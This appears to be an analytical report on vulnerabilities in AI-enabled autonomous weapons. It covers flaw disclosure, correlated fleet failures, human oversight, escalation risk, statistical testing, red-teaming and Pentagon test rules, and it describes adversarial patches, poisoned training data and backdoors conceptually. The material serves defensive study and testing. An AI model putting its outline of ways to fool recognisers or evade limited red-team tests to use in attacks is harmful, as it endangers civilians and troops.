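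Fixing even a fault in the ordinary code around a model can require retraining the model. Cameras often record more pixels than a model accepts, so a separate function first shrinks each picture. Musser and colleagues point out that most machine-learning libraries use image-processing functions that attackers can exploit, although safer ones are easy to substitute. However, a model trained on pictures processed by one function does not readily adapt to pictures processed by another. Changing the function might take an afternoon, but the recogniser might then need weeks of training and testing before anyone can use it.

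### The 2023 workshop report

The report by Musser and colleagues came out of a workshop in July 2022, where security specialists, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials discussed whether AI flaws differ from other software flaws. Its definition of a vulnerability comes from a CERT guide for people who disclose flaws. Under this definition, a vulnerability is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause may be a coding error, a design decision, a change in the environment or an unexpected interaction between systems.

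The report defines an AI vulnerability as a vulnerability in an AI system, which includes the sensors, hardware and hand-written rules as well as the model. The definition therefore covers attacks on a model's mathematics and on the way the model works with other components. It doesn't require the flaw to be secret or repairable, so it is much broader than "zero-day" and clearly includes spoofing and printed patches.

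The definition is less helpful with decoys. The workshop found deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and gave the example of someone whose sunglasses make it harder for a face recogniser to identify them. The wearer could be attacking the system or just shading their eyes. Whether something counts as a vulnerability depends on the security policy, which for many weapons may be only implied. An inflatable tank can make a drone violate a policy of attacking nothing except real military vehicles, but attacking the decoy is no violation if the policy is to attack whatever looks like a tank to a trained soldier. A buyer who wants a definite answer would have to write the policy down before testing starts.

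The participants agreed that the existing procedures for numbering flaws, scoring their severity and coordinating their disclosure were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities, and they did not want a separate set for AI. They warned organisations not to give the work to existing security teams without more training and resources. Several thought that AI vulnerabilities were in some ways less like ordinary software flaws and more like algorithmic bias, which also results from poor data and design choices.

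The workshop's main reservation was that a complete fix may be impossible. It therefore expected more owners to keep using systems with known vulnerabilities and to reduce the risk by other means. An army might, for instance, restrict a drone with an unreliable recogniser to areas without civilians. The flaw would no longer be secret, but an enemy could still exploit it.

### Numbering AI flaws

The security industry keeps two main kinds of list, which *SEEK* (2026) describes as complementary. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as trusting a declared length. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product, such as the missing check in one version of a map reader. Under the CVE programme's definition, quoted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), a flaw can get a number only if it harms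 the product's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Adversarial inputs are hard to list as flaws in particular products. In March 2020, CERT/CC published a single note covering all neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent. It warned that an attacker who can influence the input can force such a model to make errors of the attacker's choosing. One example was a 2019 demonstration on a closed course, in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the note describes no particular product, and it left the severity-scoring fields blank. It knew of no "specific practical solution". A programme manager choosing between two recognisers would learn little from the note, since it applies equally to both.

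NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should almost never get a CVE number. A number should track a "discrete, fixable" weakness, whereas adversarial inputs exploit a property that all models share. On this view, a model that mislabels such an input is working as trained, and the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit hostile inputs. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a backdoor that someone planted by poisoning the training data, because it belongs to a specific file that users can identify and replace. Of the model flaws, this kind of backdoor also best fits the four conditions.

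NVIDIA supplies AI hardware and software, so it has an interest in not having CVE numbers assigned to its models. Its argument also suits online services better than weapons. A service can require users to log in and block anyone who sends thousands of suspicious queries. A drone's camera takes in whatever is in front of it, and the software around the model may have no independent way to detect that a scene is hostile.

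Official practice seems to be moving in a similar direction. In December 2024 a working group of the CVE Program (2024) was preparing a survey on which flaws in AI technology should qualify for CVE numbers. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook and told the CVE Board (2025) that the fault is usually in the software built around a model, not in the model. MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), a list of weakness types, also gained an entry for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

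Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. The system classified 1.05 percent as ordinary flaws in the software supply chain for AI, and only 0.52 percent, or roughly 670 entries, as adversarial attacks on AI. The agents probably misclassified some entries, which could matter a good deal with a share this small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, in the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer effort to list such flaws separately. The number of ordinary vulnerabilities is rising. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reported that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had set out a framework for improving the quality of CVE data.

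The small number of AI entries in both lists is poor evidence that flaws in models are rare. Every model makes mistakes, so someone reporting a flaw has to show that the model fails unusually often on a certain kind of input. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* makes a similar point about statistical validity and proposes the broader term "flaw" for problems that the CVE definition excludes. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states. An investigator may find an intruder's program on a hacked computer, but missing a truck leaves a recogniser unchanged.

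Public vulnerability lists would omit most flaws in weapons because armies do not want to publish them. A flaw in a commercial part, such as the system software of a Jetson board, could still appear on one, where the enemy could also read about it.

### Secrets without a list

The term "zero-day" fits flaws in a recogniser as well as flaws in a parser, at least with respect to secrecy and surprise. An enemy who finds a message, pattern or trigger that the maker has never seen can keep it secret until the first day of a war, and the weapon's good record until then would not reveal the flaw.

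The word "zero-day" is misleading when it suggests a finite list of bugs that gets shorter as engineers fix them. Even for code this is optimistic, because new software brings new bugs and patches sometimes add their own. But a single bug in code can affect a great many inputs. Countless different messages might crash a parser because of the same missing check, and adding that check prevents all of those crashes.

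Nobody knows how to sort a model's failures so neatly. A tiny colour image can consist of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which allows 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, images. Most are meaningless static, but the rest are still far too many to check, and correcting the model's label for one image doesn't reliably fix other errors with a similar cause.

A maker's contractual promise to repair every reported flaw within 30 days is more useful for a parser than for a recogniser. The maker of a recogniser could keep the promise by retraining the model against each reported pattern, but an enemy could still print new ones. A buyer would learn more from a measured limit on how often attackers with stated knowledge and resources succeed against the current model, including with patterns its developers have not seen.

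## What autonomy changes when a flaw is exploited

An enemy who keeps a flaw secret until the first day of a war could use it against piloted drones as well as autonomous ones. The argument that autonomy makes the result worse has four premises: every copy of the weapon carries the flaw, no operator is in a position to notice when someone exploits it, the weapon attacks before anyone can intervene, and nobody can patch or recall the weapon if it is out of contact.

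Most of this argument comes from two papers. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares weapons that choose their own targets with similar weapons that wait for a person's approval. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, considers how cyber attacks might affect autonomous weapons. Neither paper had much evidence from combat to draw on. Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist" and argued from accidents with air-defence missiles, nuclear power stations and automated share trading.

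### One flaw in a thousand drones

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing in an operation because of a fault of its own, such as a cracked circuit board. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001, or 1. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically differs from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 1.

Now suppose the circuit boards are perfect, but every drone has the same software flaw, and there is a 0.001 chance that the enemy will use it against the whole fleet. The expected number of failures is still one. But either no drone fails or all 1,000 do, so the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 32.

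| | Separate faults | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | About 1 | About 32 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

An army can easily replace one drone, but losing 1,000 in a morning to a shared flaw could leave a stretch of front undefended. Until the enemy exploits the flaw, that fleet will also usually have a better record than one whose drones fail separately, because the flaw causes no failures before then.

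Buying more drones doesn't reduce the risk from a shared flaw. When faults are separate, the share of the fleet that fails becomes more predictable as the fleet grows, but a shared flaw causes either every drone to fail or none, whatever the fleet's size. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents in finance. Under a standard class of risk measures, a shock to a model that all the agents use counts in full, however many agents there are.

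Sending several weapons at one target also protects less against failure when the weapons share a flaw. If five drones attack a bridge and each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all five fail one time in 100,000, but if the 10 percent chance comes from a shared flaw, all five fail one time in ten. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly warns that AI agents built on one model can all fail on the same input. Buying several designs would help, although *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which separately generated programs still shared many failures.

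The calculation describes the worst case, because the enemy still has to get the exploit to every drone. A tampered update could reach the whole fleet, and a radio message could reach every drone in range that listens for it. A pattern on a truck roof affects only the drones that fly over that truck. The fleet may also carry several versions of the software. Failures would then be only partly linked, but even a weak link matters. If the correlation between any two drones is ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

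np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of drones and p is each drone's chance of failing. With 1,000 drones and a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation is already 3.3 instead of 1.

Drones that relay each other's messages could also pass an exploit along. In the simplest model, the exploit dies out if each compromised drone compromises fewer than one other on average, and can spread through the fleet if the average is above one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* finds a similarly sharp threshold for agents that share tools or passwords.

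The figure of 0.001 is invented, and a real enemy does not attack at random. A flaw in 1,000 drones is worth more effort to find than a flaw in ten, so the chance of an attack probably rises with the size of the fleet.

Software flaws also affect weapons with human operators. Scharre describes how eight piloted F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line. In an autonomous weapon, the software also chooses the targets. People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same mistake in the same way. Such a shared mistake becomes more likely if they all rely on the same computer display.

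### Whether an operator would notice

Vignard expects a shared flaw to go unnoticed for longer in an autonomous weapon, because its operators are further from it in space and time. Without contact, they can't tell whether it is working properly or an enemy has compromised it. Even with contact, they may not be able to tell. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts called "non-human", and Vignard argues that operators who get used to such surprises can no longer treat odd behaviour as a sign that something is wrong.

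But operators who do have screens and alarms often miss intruders, as the GAO's review of American weapon tests showed. They can also believe false information. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed. The operator accepted the label and authorised the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation later criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". The error was accidental, but an attacker who could put the same label on the screen would probably have got the same approval.

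*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which an enemy hacks an armed robot that accompanies a platoon. The robot gives false warnings, and the soldier teamed with it shoots and kills a comrade. The robot never fires, so a rule that only people may open fire would not have prevented the death.

People are more likely to catch a false report when it makes no sense. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. An enemy who understood this would try to make a false target look plausible. A human operator therefore seems more useful against crude manipulation than against careful deception.

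### How much harm a weapon does before someone stops it

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do if it failed, before a person could correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to correct it. To show the effect of autonomy, he compares four weapons, two of them hypothetical, that could use the same sensor and program to find enemy radars.

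| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | What it could do if the program misidentified targets |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The operator, before launch | Hit one wrong target within view during a flight of about four and a half minutes |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | Search for more than two and a half hours and hit one wrong target |
| Drone that asks for approval | The operator, for each target | Hit one wrong target, after which the operator can refuse further shots |
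| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Attack wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

The program makes the same error each time, so the differences come from how much freedom each weapon has to act on it. Like the Harpy, most of the small attack drones in Ukraine can explode only once. A compromised drone of the type that hit Zaporizhzhia could still kill several people, but it could not attack a second target.

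For such weapons, the greater danger is that their owner keeps launching them. An army that launches 20 drones an hour will send out 60 if it takes three hours to realise that something is wrong, and 960, nearly the whole fleet in the example, if it takes two days. The pilot of an ordinary drone might see the problem on video within seconds, but the owner of a drone without a radio link may have to wait for news reports or for another drone to photograph the damage.

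The Patriot case gives some support to Scharre's view that people limit harm even when they fail to prevent it. After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its Patriots on standby, but they still shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion therefore hit friendly aircraft. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version might have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft across Iraq, which the Patriots did not do. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* likewise says armies have a reason to keep a person in the chain of decision, because friendly fire could happen too fast for people to interrupt.

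An operator also needs a shutoff that the same flaw can't disable. Scharre notes that crews of automatic defensive guns and missiles are on the same ship or base as the weapons and can physically switch them off. A distant supervisor has to stop the weapon through software, and an exploit that causes unintended attacks might also lock the supervisor out.

### Patching and recall in the field

Vignard lists three ways an owner could respond after learning of a flaw in a weapon already in the field: patch it remotely, recall it, or at least shut it down safely. All three require some contact with the weapon, unless a timer or another built-in condition shuts it down. If the flaw is in the radio software, using the radio to fix it may be unsafe.

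Weapons in storage are easier to reach, but patching them still takes time. If connecting and updating each drone takes five minutes, one technician needs about 83 hours to update 1,000 drones, and eight technicians need a little over ten. That assumes the drones are in one place and a tested patch exists. Throwing away a batch of cheap drones may be quicker than patching them.

The owner first has to know about the flaw. Vignard cites a 2016 estimate that software flaws went unfixed for ten months on average. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was present in many of the world's computers for almost two and a half years before anyone publicly identified it. These figures come from ordinary computers, and AI systems that search code may have shortened such delays since then.

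Vignard also warns that a long deployment gives an enemy more time to find and use a flaw. NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, sent an uncrewed vessel called Lightfish across the Atlantic between 30 June and 9 September 2025, while staff monitored it remotely. An armed vessel on a similar voyage without contact would be exposed for ten weeks to anyone who could get near it.

A cheap attack drone may fly for only a few minutes, which leaves an enemy almost no time to experiment on it. But an enemy who has recovered an earlier drone of the same model can experiment in a laboratory and arrive with a finished exploit that might take less than a second to deliver. Short flights therefore protect a new model much better than one whose wrecks the enemy has been collecting for a year.

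Frequent updates can make those wrecks less useful to the enemy. Makers of drones for the war in Ukraine have a strong reason to update their software often, because jamming methods keep changing. If they replace a program every month and the enemy needs two months to turn a wreck into an exploit, the exploit will often be out of date. This works only if the update changes the faulty part. A new target recogniser won't fix an old error in the message parser, which might survive dozens of updates.

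The most radical protection is to remove the radio link, as the builders of the Zaporizhzhia drone did. Scharre accepts that this closes one route of attack but says that malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB stick. Van de Pol (2021) similarly says in *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* that weapons isolated from other networks may still have radios, radars and maintenance ports that an attacker could use.

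Scharre's main objection is that an owner who cuts the link can no longer take back control. He calls full autonomy "a strange choice" for someone worried about hacking, because it lowers the chance of a successful attack but may greatly increase the harm. If it made a successful attack five times less likely and ten times more harmful, the expected harm would double. His objection is convincing for a long-range drone with many missiles, but weaker for a small drone with one warhead, especially where jamming would probably have cut the link anyway.

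Designers who keep the link must decide what the weapon does when the link fails. Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one goes on to find and attack new targets. An enemy can exploit any of these. Jamming makes a fail-safe weapon much less useful, and it cuts a fail-deadly weapon off from the only person who could have stopped it.

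### What an exploit can achieve

The fleet calculation counts all failures equally, but they differ in severity and in how much autonomy contributes to them. A missed target is the least serious. A drone that overlooks a truck because of a pattern printed on the truck's roof wastes one warhead, the same loss as if a pilot had overlooked a truck under a camouflage net.

A flaw that crashes the software could disable a large part of a fleet, which might decide a battle at the right moment. But piloted drones that depend on the same software would be disabled too.

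Autonomy makes the most difference when an exploit changes whom the weapon attacks. If an enemy altered the permitted attack area in a piloted drone's mission file, the pilot might still recognise a market or a friendly trench and hold fire. Scharre points out that a person who receives the coordinates of their own base can dismiss them as an error, but a program without the wider context can't. He expects enemies to have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons on their owners. Redirecting a weapon is harder than disabling it, though, because the enemy has to control what it does next, whereas almost any crash will disable it.

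Capture does less immediate harm but may lead to more later, since a drone that lands intact gives the enemy another copy to study. A pilot who loses control of a drone knows it, and the army can change its codes. But if a drone sends no signals, the army may assume that it hit something or crashed.

Finally, a successful attack on one drone could take every weapon of its type out of use. Vignard expects that if a weapon attacked civilians or friendly troops, the army might ground every weapon of that class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an enemy. The army might ground them even if it only suspected that an enemy had exploited the weapon.

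Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another boat hit the stalled one and vaulted over its deck. According to DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025), after this and other mishaps the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the boats' autonomy software. Neither account mentions an attack. Pausing a contract is much easier than grounding drones in a war, when a commander may prefer a suspect weapon to none.

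### Malfunction or attack

Investigators often have little evidence after a weapon malfunctions. An attack drone usually destroys its own computer when it explodes, and the enemy may have any surviving parts. If the drone had no radio link, there may be no record of its flight. An exploit can also run entirely in the computer's temporary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Even if investigators find the flaw that caused the failure, they may not be able to tell whether an enemy sent the input that triggered it or the weapon met a similar input by chance.

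An intact copy of the weapon can help investigators distinguish a malfunction from an attack. If they reproduce the failure using only normal inputs, a malfunction becomes much more likely. Failing to reproduce it proves little, because they may not have found the right conditions. A malfunction can also resemble an attack by making many weapons fail together, as happened when the F-22s crossed the International Date Line.

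Better evidence doesn't always settle the question. After the Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Army had the launcher, the crew and friendly witnesses. Its investigators found that the battery had reacted to a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and had fired because it was in automatic mode. But they never established why its missile then hit that aircraft.

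Share trading leaves far better records than combat, yet investigators still disagreed about what caused the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost almost 10 percent of its value within minutes. American regulators first blamed a program that had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell. Five years later, the Justice Department charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined. A weapon could fail in the same way if an enemy manipulated a system that was already close to failing.

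The owner may also have reasons not to be frank. A government whose drone has killed civilians might prefer to blame an enemy hacker. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) warns that a government might blame a malfunction for an attack it ordered. Outsiders could rarely check either story without access to the software.

### How a hidden flaw could widen a conflict

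Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two ways a state can escalate a conflict without meaning to. In accidental escalation, the state did not intend the act, as when a weapon malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, it acts deliberately but does not know that the other side sees the act as crossing a line. They warn that enemies could hack uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons, or that operators could lose control of them, and that either kind of escalation could follow.

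Suppose two states are in a crisis, and one state's autonomous patrol boat fires on the other's warship. The owner may have ordered the attack, the software may have failed, or a third state may have used a zero-day to start a war between the other two. If the owner didn't order the attack, it might not know whether the software failed or was exploited. It could apologise, but the other government would expect to hear the same apology after a deliberate attack. Scharre makes this point about the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet Union could have asked Washington whether it had launched missiles but would have had no reason to believe a denial.

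A third state would also be harder to deter if it thought nobody could trace the exploit. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that the threat of punishment deters only aggressors who think they might get caught. Automatic retaliation would leave even less time for doubt, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that such retaliation could turn an accident into a war.

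Horowitz and colleagues found that past accidents had often raised tensions between countries but had not led to escalation. Governments usually had time to investigate and good reasons to avoid a war, and those reasons would remain if the weapon were autonomous. The strike on Zaporizhzhia was also unlikely to start a conflict, because Russia and Ukraine had already been at full-scale war for more than four years.

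The risk is probably greatest before fighting begins. Scharre notes that nobody can send a Harpy on patrol because it does not come back, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A reusable autonomous drone could patrol a disputed border for weeks with its weapons active, and a flaw in its software could then cause it to fire the first shot.

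## What testing can and cannot show

Before sending an armed autonomous boat to a disputed border, its owner would want evidence that it is unlikely to fire by mistake. The usual way to get this evidence is to run the weapon or its software many times and count the failures. This works fairly well for accidents but poorly for a flaw that an enemy already knows about.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

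If a target recogniser correctly labels 3,000 test scenes, picked at random from the kind it will process in use, its failure rate may still be above zero. An error that occurs once in 10,000 scenes would have a 74 percent chance of not appearing in the test. But testers can calculate the highest failure rate at which a perfect result would still be plausible.

If p is the chance of a failure on one scene, the chance of no failures on n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p that would make a clean record a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

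(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

If a recogniser makes no errors in a test, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, at about three divided by the number of scenes. After 3,000 scenes without a failure, testers can therefore claim that it fails at most about once in 1,000 scenes. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent. A single failure in the 3,000 would have raised the limit from 0.001 to about 0.0016.

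Stronger claims quickly require much more testing. To support a limit of one failure in a million, testers need three million trials without a failure. If each trial is a flight and they manage ten a day, this will take about 820 years. A simulator is much faster, but testers can only get evidence that it resembles real flight by flying.

The trials also have to be independent of each other. If the 3,000 scenes are video frames from 30 flights, and the frames from each flight look much alike, the testers have closer to 30 trials, and the limit is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The scenes must also resemble those the weapon will encounter in use. Even a large set of summer pictures with no failures is weak evidence about how the weapon will perform in a winter campaign.

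### When an enemy chooses the scene

The failure rate depends on which scenes turn up. Let f(x) be 1 if the recogniser fails on scene x and 0 if it doesn't, and let q(x) be the chance that scene x turns up. The failure rate is then

p = Σ q(x) f(x).

Testers draw scenes at random to estimate how often the recogniser fails when scenes appear with their ordinary frequency. An enemy can raise the failure rate without changing the recogniser, by changing how often each scene appears. If the enemy knows one scene on which the recogniser fails and can present it every time, the failure rate is 100%.

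Suppose the recogniser fails on any scene that contains a certain mark, and that the mark occurs naturally in one scene in a billion. The chance that the mark appears in 3,000 trials is about three in a million. Testers would need about three billion scenes for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. But an enemy who knows the mark can paint it on every truck. Even if they paint only one truck in ten, the recogniser will fail on about 10 percent of trucks, 100 times the limit that the tests supported.

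The tests were accurate, and the recogniser still fails less than once in 1,000 ordinary scenes. But a commander who reads the 0.001 as a measure of security has misunderstood it. Shipp and colleagues made the related point in 2020 that fields such as cyber defence needed to understand better when a percentage is the right measure of risk and when a single rare, catastrophic attack matters more.

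Testers can add known attacks to their trials and report a separate failure rate for each. Shipp and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into data poisoning, advised testers to choose the targeted labels at random, because some are easier to attack than others. They also advised relying on statistics instead of single striking examples. These rates are useful, but they apply only to attacks the testers thought of.

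### What a red team's result depends on

A red team searches for failures in a system by attacking it as an enemy might. Its members first agree with the system's owner on which enemy to imitate and what counts as success, such as making a drone leave its permitted area. They then study the system, guess where it might be weak, try an attack and use the result to choose the next one. If an attack works, they record the steps so that the owner can repeat it and later check the repair.

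A successful attack proves that the weapon has a flaw, but a failed one is much harder to interpret, because another team, or the same team a month later, might succeed.

The time available makes a large difference. Take a flaw that a team would need 100 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it on any day. The chance of finding it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/100).

If a skilled team has a 1 percent chance each day of finding a particular flaw in a drone, a red team has about a 7 percent chance of finding it in a seven-day test. An equally skilled enemy team that works on a captured drone for a year has a 97 percent chance. The red team's report would probably not mention the flaw, even if the team made no mistakes.

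Access can partly make up for lack of time, as the Pentagon's testers have argued. Testers with the source code can start looking for missing checks immediately. An owner who expects the enemy to recover drones should give testers at least what a recovered drone contains, and probably more.

A team's skill depends partly on its background. Network specialists might never think of painting a roof, and image-recognition researchers might never examine the radio. If either team finds nothing, the owner learns little about the part the team did not understand.

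The result also depends on whether the testers know the defences. A drone might compare its colour and thermal cameras and abort the attack if they disagree. Testers who don't know this may design a pattern for the colour camera alone, see it fail and conclude that the recogniser is robust. Testers who do know may add a heat source or look for a flaw in the comparison. The uninformed test is a fair imitation of the first week of a war, but the informed test is the better guide once the enemy has examined a wrecked drone.

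A buyer learns almost nothing from being told only that a drone passed its red-team test. The buyer would learn more from a report that four testers, including a radio engineer and an image-recognition specialist, had the source code and two drones for 60 days and could not redirect either drone. The buyer could then judge whether a likely enemy could do more.

### Estimating what two teams missed

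If two red teams examine the same software separately, comparing their lists of flaws gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and later checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. Team A found 5 of team B's 15 flaws, or one third. If it also found one third of all the flaws in the software, there must be 60. In general, the estimate is

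N ≈ ab/m,

where a and b are the numbers that each team found and m is the number in common. Here N is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 are still unfound.

With so few shared flaws, chance has a large effect on the estimate. If the teams had shared three flaws instead of five, the estimate would have been 100 flaws, with 68 unfound. Eight shared flaws would have given an estimate of about 38, with 10 or 11 unfound.

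A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Both teams will probably find the default password, and both may miss an error that appears only when two rare messages arrive together. Easy flaws increase the overlap between the teams' lists, which lowers the estimate. For example, a program might have 40 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, with each team having a 50 percent chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 2 percent chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team would find 24 flaws, and about 10 would be on both lists. The estimate would then be just under 60 flaws, although the program has 240.

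The same error appears in the general formula. If each team has a chance pᵢ of finding flaw i, the estimate comes to roughly

(Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ²,

which is never larger than the true number of flaws and equals it only if all the chances are the same. Flaws that neither team could have found add nothing to either sum. The lists of 20 and 15 would look the same if the software also had 1,000 such flaws.

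Two teams that run the same fuzzer, or ask the same language model to read the code, will tend to find and miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. If one team concentrates on the radio and the other on the cameras, they will have few flaws in common and the estimate will be too high. But when both teams have examined the whole system, the owner should treat 30 unfound flaws as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

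The method suits ordinary code better than learned models. If two teams each design 20 patterns that defeat a recogniser, their lists will probably have no patterns in common, so m will be zero and the formula will give no result. The teams could group their patterns by cause, but nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### DARPA's red team for battlefield AI

Red teams have attacked the networks and software of American weapons for years, but attacks on learned models in the field are newer. DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme to build a red team for AI in military ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. It argues that researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or well-controlled settings, so the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

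The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, likewise told DARPA that nobody has a well-developed way to assess AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities. As manager, he has reasons to stress the gap the programme is meant to fill. But he also wrote with Shipp in 2020 that researchers had not sufficiently investigated how to evaluate the security of AI models, so at least one specialist thought the gap had lasted about five years.

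DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains how the team will work. Some contractors invent attacks, another combines them into a toolkit, and a government team carries them out in exercises that last at least seven days. The targets include a ground vehicle and a drone, each with more than one kind of sensor, and the attackers have to account for all the sensors. They also have to deliver each attack themselves, for example by hacking a sensor to corrupt its images or by placing a printed patch in the vehicle's surroundings. The exercises should help determine whether attacks from academic papers are practical in war.

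The exercises compare four levels of access, which DARPA calls white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. They range from full knowledge of the system to, presumably, none. If the same team attacks the same drone at each level, the results should show how much the owner gains by keeping the design secret. DARPA doesn't limit the team's computing power but measures how much the team uses, so the results may also give some idea of how much an enemy would need for an attack. The team will also test poisoned training data and attacks that are hard to detect.

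SABER excludes some kinds of flaw. It covers small models that classify what their sensors detect, but not generative models, which produce text or images. Attackers may exploit ordinary software only to make the AI fail, so an error that merely crashed the drone's map reader would seem not to count. DARPA also rules out cyber attacks on the command posts that control the vehicles. The programme aims to assess vulnerabilities, not to make the vehicles more robust, though DARPA will share what it learns with the defenders.

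DARPA's descriptions of SABER give no results. Contractors need the agency's approval to publish anything, and participants in the exercises need at least a secret-level security clearance, so outsiders may never see the most useful findings. Seven days is a short time to search for an unknown flaw, but contractors effectively have longer because they can develop attacks between exercises and DARPA gives them general information about the targets in advance.

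### The Pentagon's test guidance

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the most detailed American requirements. It took effect in December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does. For these systems, the live-fire tests must include poisoned data, inputs designed to evade the model, and attempts to extract information.

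The manual also requires testers to withhold a set of test data from the developers. This set must have no examples in common with the training data, and it should include some unlike anything the model has trained on. Without this secrecy, a developer who trains 20 versions of a recogniser, each with a true failure rate of 0.001, could run all of them on the same 3,000 scenes and submit the one with the best score. Each version has a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a failure, so if their errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will do so. Applying the rule of three to that version alone would make it look better than it is.

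Contracts should give testers access to training data and trained models so they can examine more than the model's answers. Under the manual, they should evaluate the whole weapon as well as the model, because a model may behave differently after engineers compress it to fit a smaller computer.

The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The Pentagon intends to add them when test procedures mature. General rules for operational testing presumably still cover weapons that use these methods. But a jet that learned its tactics in simulated fights would fall outside the manual's specific requirements, even though a policy of that kind can fail badly against an opponent who has studied it, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

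The Pentagon mostly offers advice on testing during development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends adversarial and continuous testing, but it is explicitly not a directive. It warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios, and that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete or untestable. It also notes that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety towards the designer, developer and tester. Following this advice does not give a programme an agreed figure for how much adversarial testing is enough.

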